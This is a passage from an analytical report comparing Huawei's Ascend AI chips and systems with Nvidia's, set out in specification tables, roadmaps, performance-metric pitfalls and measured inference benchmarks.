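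The Ascend 950PR (for prefill and recommender systems) and 950DT (for decode and training) use the same logic dies, but the 950DT's memory is at least two and a half times as fast. A memory speed given only for "the Ascend 950" could therefore be off by that much. Each type also comes in several versions, with 28, 32 or 36 active cores and 96 or 144 GB of memory for the 950DT, and 28 or 32 cores for the 950PR.

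### Whether the 950 matched its announcement

In September 2025 Xu announced that the 950 would perform 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. Readers can check Huawei's products against these figures by dividing each system's total operations a second by its number of chips.

| | Announced | Top 950DT version | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Atlas 650E server | Atlas 350 card |
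|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 950PR and 950DT | 950DT | 950DT | 950DT | 950PR |
| Active cores | Not given | 36 | 32 (inferred) | 28 (inferred) | 28 |
| 4-bit speed (trillion a second) | 2,000 | 2,007 | 1,783 | 1,560 | 1,561 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion a second) | 1,000 | 1,034 | 919 | 804 | 804 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion a second) | Not given | 547 | 486 | 425 | 425 |
| Memory | 128 GB (PR), 144 GB (DT) | 144 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB | 112 GB |
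| Memory speed (TB a second) | 1.6 (PR), 4 (DT) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |

The core counts for the SuperPoD and the server are inferred from their speeds, which match the white paper's figures for 32 and 28 cores almost exactly. Only the 36-core version reaches the announced speeds, and none of these three products uses it. Their chips are 11% to 22% slower at 4 bits than announced, and the 950DTs have a third less memory. Neither version of the 950PR can reach 2,000 trillion operations per second, so Xu's figure for "the Ascend 950 chips" was too high for the 950PR.

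The link speed is also lower in practice. Huawei announced the chip's maximum, about 2 terabytes a second across 18 ports. Each chip in the SuperPoD has 1.68 terabytes a second, equal to exactly 15 ports. In a single Atlas 650E server, each chip has 784 gigabytes a second, equal to seven ports, one for each of the other chips.

Huawei has kept to its timetable more closely than to its specifications. The Atlas 350 went on sale on 20 March 2026, within the promised quarter, and 950-based systems were in commercial use by September. But Huawei's product page still lists a maximum of 1,024 chips for its largest system, well short of the SuperPoD of up to 8,192 chips that Xu promised for the fourth quarter of 2026.

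Huawei does not give a power figure for the 950DT chip alone. The Atlas 650E draws up to 14.5 kilowatts, or about 1.8 per chip, and the SuperPoD's 64-chip cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 per chip. Both totals include ordinary processors and other equipment, so the chip itself uses less.

### The roadmaps of 2025 and 2026

Huawei revised its plans for later chips in September 2026. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives figures for each chip, based on an article in The Register. Lockwood, who had read Wang's keynote, could not tell where The Register's figures for the 960DT came from, so those figures are less certain than the dates.

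| Chip | Roadmap | Due | 8-bit speed (trillion a second) | 4-bit speed (trillion a second) | Memory | Memory speed (TB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 2025 | Late 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 8 |
| 960DT | 2026 | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 |
| 960PR | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 GB | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2025 | Late 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Not given | At least 12 |
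| 970 | 2026 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2026 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 GB | 38.4 |

The 960's memory figures in the 2025 plan are based on the assumption that Xu meant twice those of the larger 950DT. Huawei has since split the 960 into two chips and moved both to earlier dates, the 960DT by three quarters and the 960PR by one quarter.

*Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) highlights that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double the original target. Its 8-bit speed is unchanged. For the 970, Huawei raised the 4-bit target by 75% and cut the 8-bit target by 10%. The new roadmap is therefore more ambitious for work that can use 4-bit numbers, mainly inference, but slightly less ambitious for work that needs 8 bits.

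The 960 SuperPoD that Wang presented is smaller than the one Xu described in 2025, with 4,096 chips rather than up to 15,488. Lockwood lists the new system as the Atlas 960E, so Huawei may still intend to build the larger one. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of the new numbers "still need a datasheet". Judging by the 950, the first products may have fewer active cores and less memory than the roadmap implies.

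### Why Huawei leaves things out

The best-supported explanation for Huawei's omissions is that it is protecting its suppliers. Huawei publishes its chips' speeds, memory sizes and even the internal structure of their cores, but not the foundry or the memory maker, which are the facts US investigators would most want. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, and stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before controls on that memory took effect. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* also describes the 910C as dependent on foreign suppliers. The omissions fit this motive, but the evidence is circumstantial because Huawei has not explained why it leaves these facts out.

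Fear of competitors explains much less. Huawei has published the design of its cores and announced chips three years ahead, which a company worried about rivals would be unlikely to do. It has also opened much of its software and the protocol that links its chips.

There is good indirect evidence that Huawei's yields are poor. Chipmakers commonly switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a slower version, which would explain why Huawei's products use 28 or 32 cores out of 36. The 950's logic dies are also much smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from each wafer. However, Nvidia also sells chips with some units switched off, and few chipmakers publish their yields. Poor yields explain why the products fall short of what Huawei announced better than they explain why it withholds information.

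Marketing affects which figures Huawei emphasises. The speeds it announced are for a version that its main products do not use. Huawei also advertises the total link speed of its SuperPoDs, but Epoch AI says it does not advertise the speed between distant chips or between two halves of the system. Those figures would probably be less flattering, and they would show how well thousands of chips can work together.

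Nvidia's marketing figures also need careful reading. The company often leads with sparse speeds, and it quotes link speeds as the total for both directions. In 2025 it announced its Rubin system as the NVL144, counting dies, then later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. Xu used the earlier name when he boasted that Huawei's SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many chips. Counting packages for both systems would have given a ratio of about 114, so Nvidia's higher count made Huawei's advantage look smaller. Unlike Huawei, Nvidia usually names its foundry and process, and customers around the world can test its chips.

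### Other Chinese makers

Huawei belongs to its employees and has no listed shares, so it does not have to describe its chip business to investors. Several smaller rivals do, because they have listed in Shanghai. Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX design AI chips, and Hygon also makes ordinary server processors. Their prospectuses and accounts cover sales, research spending, dependence on a few large customers and the risk of sanctions, so their sales are easier to check than Huawei's. These documents are less useful for assessing the chips themselves, because a prospectus may give a product's peak speed but not its die area, yield or speed on real work, and listed companies can ask to withhold commercially sensitive details.

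The internet companies' chip units are harder to assess. Alibaba's T-Head revealed little about its main AI chip until September 2025, when the state broadcaster CCTV showed a table of specifications in a report on a data centre. The table listed 96 GB of memory, links of 700 gigabytes a second and a power draw of 400 watts for T-Head's chip. The H20 also has 96 GB of memory, but these figures do not include the peak speed needed to calculate the T-Head chip's total processing performance (TPP).

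Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, applied for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026. It filed confidentially, which let it keep its prospectus private early in the review.

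## Why peak performance figures do not compare directly

Even when makers publish every figure, the ranking of their chips depends on which figure a reader picks. Huawei's Ascend 910C is five times as fast as Nvidia's H20 at 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory is 20% slower.

### Six chips side by side

The table below covers the fastest version of each chip and counts a whole package as one chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by Huawei's engineers Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the figures for the 910C. The figures for the 950s come from the white paper that Lockwood summarises. The H200's speeds come from Lenovo Press, and those of the B300, as used in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, come from Lockwood.

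| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 (trillion a second) | 752 | 486 | 547 | 148 | 989.5 | 2,500 |
| Dense FP8 (trillion a second) | None | 919 | 1,034 | 296 (inferred) | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| Dense FP4 (trillion a second) | None | 1,784 | 2,007 | None | None | 15,000 |
| TPP | 12,032 | 7,776 | 8,752 | 2,368 | 15,832 | 60,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 96 | 141 | 288 |
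| Memory speed (TB a second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Maximum power (W) | Unknown | Under 600 (slower version, on a card) | Unknown | 400 | 700 | 1,400 |

"None" means the chip has no hardware for the format. The 910C can still process 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) at about 1,500 trillion operations a second.

These figures put the six chips in several different orders:

| Measure | Order, highest first |
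|---|---|
| FP16 speed, or TPP | B300, H200, 910C, 950DT, 950PR, H20 |
| FP4 speed | B300, 950DT, 950PR |
| INT8 speed | H200, 910C, 950DT, 950PR, H20, B300 |
| Memory speed | B300, H200, 950DT and H20 (equal), 910C, 950PR |
| Memory size | B300, 950DT, H200, 910C and 950PR (equal), H20 |

### Why the newer Ascend has the lower TPP

Huawei announced that the 950 would perform 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second. Multiplying that by eight bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, a third below the 910C's. Using the white paper's 16-bit figure instead gives the best 950DT a TPP of 8,752. The versions in Huawei's products have lower TPPs, with 7,776 for the chips in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and 6,800 for those in the Atlas 650E server and the Atlas 350 card.

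Huawei's 950DT has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its 910C mainly because it contains less silicon. On Epoch AI's estimates of die size, the 950DT has 40% less die area than the 910C but a higher TPP per square millimetre, at about 10.9 compared with 9.0.

The 950 can still be the better chip for a model that works well with 4-bit numbers. The 910C must process these numbers in a longer format, at no more than about 1,500 trillion operations a second, while the 950DT reaches 2,007 trillion. Epoch AI describes the 950 as Huawei's most powerful chip, which is therefore true for 4-bit work but not for 16-bit work.

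Huawei's own forecasts show the same difference between training and inference. Xu said a system of 8,192 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as the older system of 384 910Cs, and run them 26.5 times as fast with the help of FP4. The new system has 21.3 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 20% less training than a 910C but 24% more inference.

The drop in TPP also affects estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI uses TPP to convert chips into "H100 equivalents". A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and the best 950DT as 0.55, so Huawei's total falls if it makes a 950DT instead of a 910C.

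Later Ascend chips should have much higher TPP scores, partly because of 4-bit arithmetic. ServerNews reports a roadmap on which the 960PR would have a TPP of 32,000, twice the 960DT's, because it is twice as fast at 4 bits. The Ascend 970 would have a TPP of 56,000, compared with 36,000 for Nvidia's B200, although it would be 20% slower than the B200 at 8 bits.

### Comparing different number formats

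Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but the B300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Its TPP is 60,000 based on its 4-bit speed, but would be 40,000 based on its 8-bit or 16-bit speed. A rack of 72 therefore has a TPP of 4.32 million, compared with 2.88 million for the older Blackwell rack. Passing the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million takes three of the new racks or five of the old ones.

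Nvidia gained this speed by reducing performance in other formats, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains. The B300 performs only 165 trillion dense INT8 operations a second, about a ninth of the 910C's speed. A B300 owner would use FP8 instead, so this gap does not make the 910C the better chip. The 910C has no FP8, so Zuo and colleagues converted the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to INT8 to run it on that chip.

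A fair comparison uses the fastest format on each chip that keeps the model accurate enough. For an 8-bit model, that means comparing the 910C's INT8 speed with the H200's FP8 speed, which puts the 910C at 76% of the H200. Comparing the 910C's 16-bit speed with the H200's 8-bit speed would put it at 38%.

The choice of number format also changes the size of Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI says that the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950, based on 4-bit speeds of 13,500 and 2,000 trillion operations per second. That comparison uses the slower version of the B300, which goes into eight-chip servers. The rack version is 7.5 times as fast as the best 950DT at 4 bits, 4.8 times at 8 bits and 4.6 times at 16 bits, but its memory is only twice as fast.

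Even two "4-bit" figures may refer to slightly different arithmetic. Nvidia quotes the B300's speed in the NVFP4 format, while Huawei quotes the 950's in MXFP4. Both formats store a shared scale for each group of numbers, but NVFP4 uses smaller groups, which helps accuracy.

### Comparing sparse figures with dense ones

Nvidia's product page gives the H200's sparse FP16 speed, 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 910C appears to have 38% of the H200's speed when its dense speed is compared with that figure, but it has 76% when both chips' dense speeds are compared.

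Comparing a sparse figure with a dense one can also reverse the ranking of whole systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 910Cs, delivers about 300 dense petaflops at 16 bits. Nvidia lists 360 for its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but that is the sparse figure. The dense figure is 180, so Huawei's system is well ahead on this measure.

Halving the sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. At 4 bits, the GB200 rack has a speed of 1,440 petaflops sparse and 720 dense. For the newer GB300 rack, which holds 72 B300s, Nvidia gives 1,440 sparse and 1,080 dense. Comparing only the sparse figures would show no improvement between the two racks, and halving them would underestimate the GB300's dense speed by a third.

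### Comparing one die with two

Huawei's documents differ on whether the 910C's two dies count as one chip or two processors. Huawei's manual *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* describes a server with eight modules, each containing two "Ascend AI Processors". That makes 16 processors per server, where Zuo and colleagues count eight chips. A customer who rents one "processor" gets 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half the 910C's 752 trillion.

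Nvidia's H200 has one logic die and its B300 has two, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU fastest AI chip*. At 16-bit precision, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast per chip but only 26% faster per die. Buyers care about speed per chip, but speed per die or per square millimetre of silicon is more useful for estimating how much computing power a foundry can produce.

Huawei and Nvidia also count different parts of the die in their peak performance figures. Excluding the Vector units that Huawei counts would lower the best 950DT's figure from 547 trillion to about 487 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or from 55% to 49% of the H200's.

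The 910C's figure appears to include its Vector units too. CSET calculated the 910B's peak speed from 8,704 operations per core per cycle, counting both matrix and Vector units. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, 24 such cores would perform 376 trillion operations a second, which matches the published figure for one die of the 910C. Vector units contribute only about 6% of that, so they account for little of the difference between the 910C and the 950.

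### Why memory speed can matter more

DeepSeek-R1 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each token. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. At 8 bits each, those 37 billion weights take up 37 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read all of them to produce one token for one user. A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can do this at most 108 times a second, and one that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can do it at most 43 times.

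When an operator batches many users together, arithmetic becomes the limit instead. The table shows both limits for a model that uses the same 37 billion weights for every token:

| Chip | Limit for one user (tokens a second) | Users needed to occupy the arithmetic units | Limit for all users together (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 43 | 287 | 12,400 |
| 910C | 86 | 235 | 20,300 |
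| 950DT | 108 | 129 | 14,000 |
| H20 | 108 | 37 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 130 | 206 | 26,700 |
| B300 | 216 | 313 | 67,600 |

When serving one user, the 950DT is 25% faster than the 910C and no faster than the H20. With several hundred users, it is 31% slower than the 910C and 3.5 times as fast as the H20. The 950PR's slow memory slows it most when there are few users. With enough users, it comes within about 11% of the 950DT, as it does in prefill.

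A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-R1 needs many more simultaneous users. It sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert processes tokens for an average of one user in 32. To give every expert 129 users, an operator of 950DTs would need about 4,100 users at the same time. This is one reason to link hundreds of chips. Zuo and colleagues spread the model over 320 dies, with one expert on each, so that each die reads the same weights for many users.

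The calculation also treats the model as if it fitted on one chip. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 GB of memory, or at least three B300s, five 950DTs with 144 GB each, or seven H20s. Several chips can read their shares of the weights at once, so one user can get more than 108 tokens a second from a group of 950DTs if the links between them are fast enough.

Memory size limits how many conversations a system can hold at once. Eight 950DTs with 144 GB each would have 481 GB left after loading the model. The eight in Huawei's Atlas 650E server have 96 GB each, which would leave 97 GB. A third less memory per chip therefore leaves about 80% less space for conversations.

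Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve the amount of data the chip has to read and double the maximum speed for one user. Even an H20 can do this, because it can convert stored 4-bit weights to a longer format before multiplying. Fast 4-bit arithmetic therefore helps most in prefill and when a chip serves many users.

Price also changes the comparison. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei has not published an authoritative price for the 950DT, so this is only a rough guide.

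### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack in 2025

In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* published a comparison by SemiAnalysis of the two companies' leading systems at the time:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 |
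| Per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Memory speed (TB a second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link speed, one direction (TB a second) | 134 | 65 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is ahead on every total, but Nvidia's system is 3.2 times as fast per chip, 2.3 times as fast per kilowatt and almost 10 times as fast per rack. The 559 kilowatts that one CloudMatrix 384 needs could power nearly four of Nvidia's racks, which would provide about 690 petaflops.

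The power figures are estimates. SemiAnalysis' article now puts the CloudMatrix 384's power use at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's rack, instead of 3.9, and its power use per operation at 2.5 times, instead of 2.3. Nvidia's rack uses less power on both measures with either set of figures.

Link speeds can also mislead. Nvidia advertises 130 terabytes a second for its rack, almost the same as the CloudMatrix 384's 134, but Nvidia's figure counts both directions and the CloudMatrix figure counts only one. Measured the same way, Huawei's links are about twice as fast in total but less than half as fast per chip. According to Zuo and colleagues, a chip loses less than 3% of its link speed when it communicates with a chip in another server of the same system. If so, software can treat the 384 chips almost as one machine.

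Lockwood puts the price of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 at $8.2 million. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay about $3.2 million for each Nvidia GB300 rack, which has the same 16-bit speed as a GB200 rack. At those prices, Huawei's system provides 37 petaflops per million dollars and Nvidia's provides 56.

SemiAnalysis argues that high power use matters less in China because the country has plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips. That is a good reason to give performance per kilowatt less weight there, but the chip shortage makes performance per chip more important. The comparison may still be of no use to a Chinese developer choosing what to install in China, because US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's rack there without a licence.

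### The Ascend 950 systems

Huawei sells the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as a cabinet of 64 chips or as a system of 1,024. The table compares Nvidia's GB300 rack with both of these and with the 8,192-chip system that Xu announced in 2025. Most of the totals for 1,024 chips are 16 times the figures that Huawei lists for a cabinet.

| | 64 chips | 1,024 chips | 8,192 chips (announced) | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
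| Dense 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 31 | 498 | Not given | 180 |
| Dense 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 59 | 941 | 8,000 | 360 |
| Dense 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 114 | 1,826 | 16,000 | 1,080 |
| Memory (TB) | 6.1 | 98 | 1,152 | 20 |
| Memory speed (TB a second) | 256 | 4,096 | Not given | 576 |
| Link speed, both directions (TB a second) | 108 | 1,720 | 16,000 | 130 |
| Power (kW) | About 100 | About 1,600 | Not given | Not given |

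A cabinet and an Nvidia GB300 rack hold similar numbers of chips. The Nvidia rack is 9.5 times as fast as the cabinet at 4-bit precision and 5.8 times as fast at 16-bit precision. It has 3.3 times as much memory, and that memory is 2.3 times as fast, but its links are only 1.2 times as fast.

The new Huawei cabinet also looks less efficient than the CloudMatrix 384. At 16 bits, it delivers about 0.31 petaflops per kilowatt, compared with 0.54 for the older system. At 4 bits, the new cabinet delivers about 1.14. The comparison is loose because Huawei's figure for the cabinet is a rounded rating, while the CloudMatrix figure is an outside estimate for a whole system. The Huawei server with eight 950DTs delivers even less, about 0.23 petaflops per kilowatt at its maximum power.

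The announced totals for 8,192 chips are based on the fastest 950DT with 144 GB of memory. A system with the same number of chips, built from the cabinets Huawei now sells, would have about 7,500 petaflops at 8 bits, 14,600 at 4 bits and 786 terabytes of memory.

Xu said the large system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL144. That is the ratio at 8 bits, where Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* gives Nvidia's speed as 1,200 petaflops. At 4 bits Nvidia's system reaches 3,600 petaflops, so the ratio falls to 4.4. Huawei also needs far more space. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* compares Huawei's 16,000 petaflops of 4-bit computing in 160 cabinets with Nvidia's 18,000 in five.

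Total link speed becomes less informative as systems grow. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send data to the others at full speed at the same time, but outside the rack the speed per chip falls to a ninth of that. Epoch AI explains that Huawei's largest system connects chips in stages, first within a cabinet, then in groups of 1,024, and finally across eight such groups. The Huawei system's advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through links that many chips share and may arrive much more slowly.

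### What "comparable" has to specify

The 950DT has similar memory speed to the H20, and so a similar maximum speed for a single user, but it is 3.7 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The 910C has 91% of the H200's memory capacity, 76% of its 16-bit speed and 67% of its memory speed. In 2025, Huawei's system beat Nvidia's in total 16-bit speed, but not per chip, per kilowatt or per rack.

A claim about arithmetic has to name the number format and say whether the speeds are dense. It also has to say whether it counts dies, packages or whole systems. The right measure depends on the purpose:

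| Purpose of the comparison | Measure to name |
|---|---|
| Whether a chip needs a US licence | TPP and performance density |
| Training | Dense speed in the training format, with link speed and number of chips |
| Reading long prompts | Dense speed in the format the model uses |
| Producing text for few users | Memory speed |
| Producing text for many users | Dense speed, memory speed and memory size |
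| Filling a data centre with limited electricity | Dense speed per kilowatt for the whole system |

Showing that two chips are comparable in actual use also requires measuring both on the same model, with the same number of users and the same limit on waiting time.

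## What measured performance shows

Chips rarely come close to their published peak speeds in real work. Throughput is the number of tokens a chip processes or produces each second across all its users. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job uses.

Zuo and colleagues at Huawei measured both stages of inference, prefill and decode, when they ran DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix384. In prefill, each 910C processed 5,655 tokens a second. The model needs about 74 billion operations per token, two for each of the 37 billion weights it uses, so each chip performed about 418 trillion operations a second, or 28% of its 8-bit peak. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, or about 10% of the same peak. True utilisation was somewhat higher, because these estimates leave out the work of relating each token to the earlier text.

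Low utilisation is normal in decode because memory usually limits speed. The same calculation gives about 8% for the H100 in a similar test. A good inference result is weak evidence of good training performance, which depends more on the links between chips and on reliability.

### What a fair test needs

Besides the same model and a suitable number format, a fair test needs the same prompts and the same limit on waiting time. The results for the 910C show how much these last two matter:

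| Time allowed per token | Prompt length (tokens) | Users per chip | Output per chip (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 4,096 | 24 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 4,096 | 8 | 538 |

Every row uses the same chip and model, but the highest figure is five times the lowest. Rankings can also change, as in SemiAnalysis's public tests of Nvidia and AMD chips, where each company led for some models and response speeds.

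Software can matter even more. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* tracks how fast an AMD chip ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro model over the 26 days after the model's release in April 2026. Throughput rose from 20 tokens a second to 2,256, a 110-fold increase, as programmers replaced slow general-purpose code and moved the model from 8-bit to 4-bit weights. Better software can also speed up Nvidia's chips. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the software company doubleAI says its code tripled the peak throughput that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, gets from Nvidia's B200s.

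Some figures count only the text a model writes, while others include the text it reads. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a test in which a rack of 72 GB300 chips handled about 79 billion tokens a day, or about 12,700 per chip per second. That total includes prompts, documents and conversation history, so it cannot be compared with a figure for output alone.

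The tester should also have no stake in the result. MLPerf, the best-known public benchmark, gives every company the same tasks and rules. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Vera Rubin rack led the AI agent tests in MLPerf Endpoints, whose results came out in November 2026. Huawei does not appear to have submitted the 910C or the 950 to any MLPerf round, although a server maker or laboratory could enter Ascend hardware under its own name. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes another public test, which replays long coding sessions and which SemiAnalysis ran on Nvidia and AMD chips.

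Independent testers have examined the Ascend 950, but their results don't show how it ranks against other chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed memory access on a 950PR with 28 active cores. The delay jumped when they ran more than 56 tasks at a time, as expected if each core has two Vector units, and other timings revealed two separate dies. These timings support Huawei's description of the chip's layout. The chip drew 203 watts when idle.

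In June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, studied a recording of how the 950DT schedules its work while running a DeepSeek model. They also promised to compare Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 using the same test program. That comparison would be the most useful evidence, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

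### The 910C against the H100

Early in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of the H100's performance in inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. The CloudMatrix paper, published that June, suggests a much smaller gap:

| | Prefill (tokens a second per chip) | Decode (tokens a second per chip) | Users per chip in decode | Time per token in decode |
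|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 96 | 49 ms |
| H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | 128 | 56 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 1,850 | Not given | About 50 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | 128 | About 50 ms |

On these figures, the 910C reaches about 90% of the H100's throughput in both stages, though its 8-bit peak is 76% of the H100's. The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill figure of 6,688 tokens a second, but this projection assumes the software divides work perfectly among the model's experts. The H800 profile may reflect similarly favourable conditions.

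The engineers ran only the Huawei tests and took Nvidia's results from DeepSeek and from the developers of SGLang, another open-source program for running language models. In the decode tests of both the 910C and the H100, the software guesses one extra token at each step, and the testers assumed that 70% of these guesses would be right.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise throughput per unit of peak arithmetic, where the 910C beats the H100 by 17% in decode. That is an odd measure for decode, which depends heavily on memory. Per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth, the 910C produces about 607 tokens a second and the H100 about 648, a 7% lead for the H100. The paper is good evidence that 910Cs in a large linked system can serve a demanding model well, but weaker evidence for the exact performance ratio between the two chips. The earlier 60% figure could have been right at the time, because different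 software and a smaller system might explain the difference.

Converting the model to 8-bit whole numbers did little harm to its accuracy. It scored close to DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

### MiniMax M4 on the 950DT

The Chinese developer MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). 董 reports that each 950DT produced 1,589 tokens a second in decode, with each user receiving 100 a second, so each chip served about 16 users at once.

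The figure is plausible. At two operations per weight, the chip would perform about 210 trillion operations a second, or 10% of the best 950DT's 4-bit peak, which is similar to the 910C's utilisation with DeepSeek-R1. If M4's weights take up four bits each, they occupy about 1.4 terabytes. A 950DT can read 40 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second available for each token, so reading every weight in that time would take at least 35 chips. Fewer chips would be enough if the software guesses several tokens at a time.

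The comparison with Nvidia is much less reliable. According to 董, who uses SemiAnalysis figures for Nvidia's GB300, M4's throughput on the 950DT is three times that of Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on the GB300. That ratio implies about 530 tokens a second for Kimi. Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, says M4's result matches those of rival models on the GB300. Both could be right if other models run faster than Kimi on Nvidia's chip.

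In either version, the model changes along with the chip, and MiniMax designed M4 to need little from it. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) quotes MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, as saying that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations because M4 uses sparse attention. With this technique, the model processes only a small selection of the earlier text for each new token.

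Most of a conversation's intermediate results can therefore be stored on solid-state drives, which are far cheaper than the memory in a chip's package. 金融界's *MiniMax M4依赖组件MFlashKV开源并适配华为昇腾950DT，按2026年11月均价测算全国产SSD方案可降约99.4%成本* (2026) explains how MiniMax avoids waiting for the drives. M4 selects blocks of data two layers before it needs them, and the chip fetches them while it continues computing. This makes the 950DT's memory, which is half the size of the GB300's, much less of a handicap.

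Yan credits the redesign with a 55-fold gain in M4's overall efficiency in two months. If changes to the model and its software can achieve anything like that, a threefold advantage over a different model on a different chip is almost no evidence about the chips. The GB300 would probably run M4 faster than the 950DT does. Its memory is twice as fast and its 4-bit arithmetic is 7.5 times as fast, so with equally good software it might produce between 3,200 and 11,900 tokens a second. MiniMax's advantage over Kimi would then come entirely from the model and its software, and the Huawei chip would have made that advantage smaller.

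Testing this would require running M4 on the GB300, or Kimi K3.1 on the 950DT, with the same prompts and response speed. The published result also omits conversation length, which would affect how much M4 gains from its sparse attention.

MiniMax's result still matters to anyone who has to use Chinese chips, because it shows that the 950DT can run a model of nearly three trillion weights at a comfortable reading speed for many users if the developer designs the model around the chip's weaknesses. But cheap output is worth less if the model is worse, and Yan gave M4 only 50 marks out of 100, blaming a shortage of computing power when MiniMax was building it.

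### DeepSeek's live service

DeepSeek's evidence comes from serving paying customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than V4 Pro, on Ascend chips. DeepSeek says the chips already carry large-scale user traffic but has not said what share of its traffic that is.

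*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that, with an average input of 98,000 tokens, half of all requests got their first output token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens a second. It also reports that each card earned 118 yuan (about $18) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

The 277 milliseconds mainly measure how well DeepSeek's system stores and retrieves data, not how fast the chip can read a new prompt. The input was about the length of a long novel, but 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of it was already in a store of earlier results, because users of AI agents send the same long history again with each request. Only about 2,800 tokens per request were new. Reusing this much of the input is normal for this kind of work, and the rate in SemiAnalysis' coding benchmark is above 95%.

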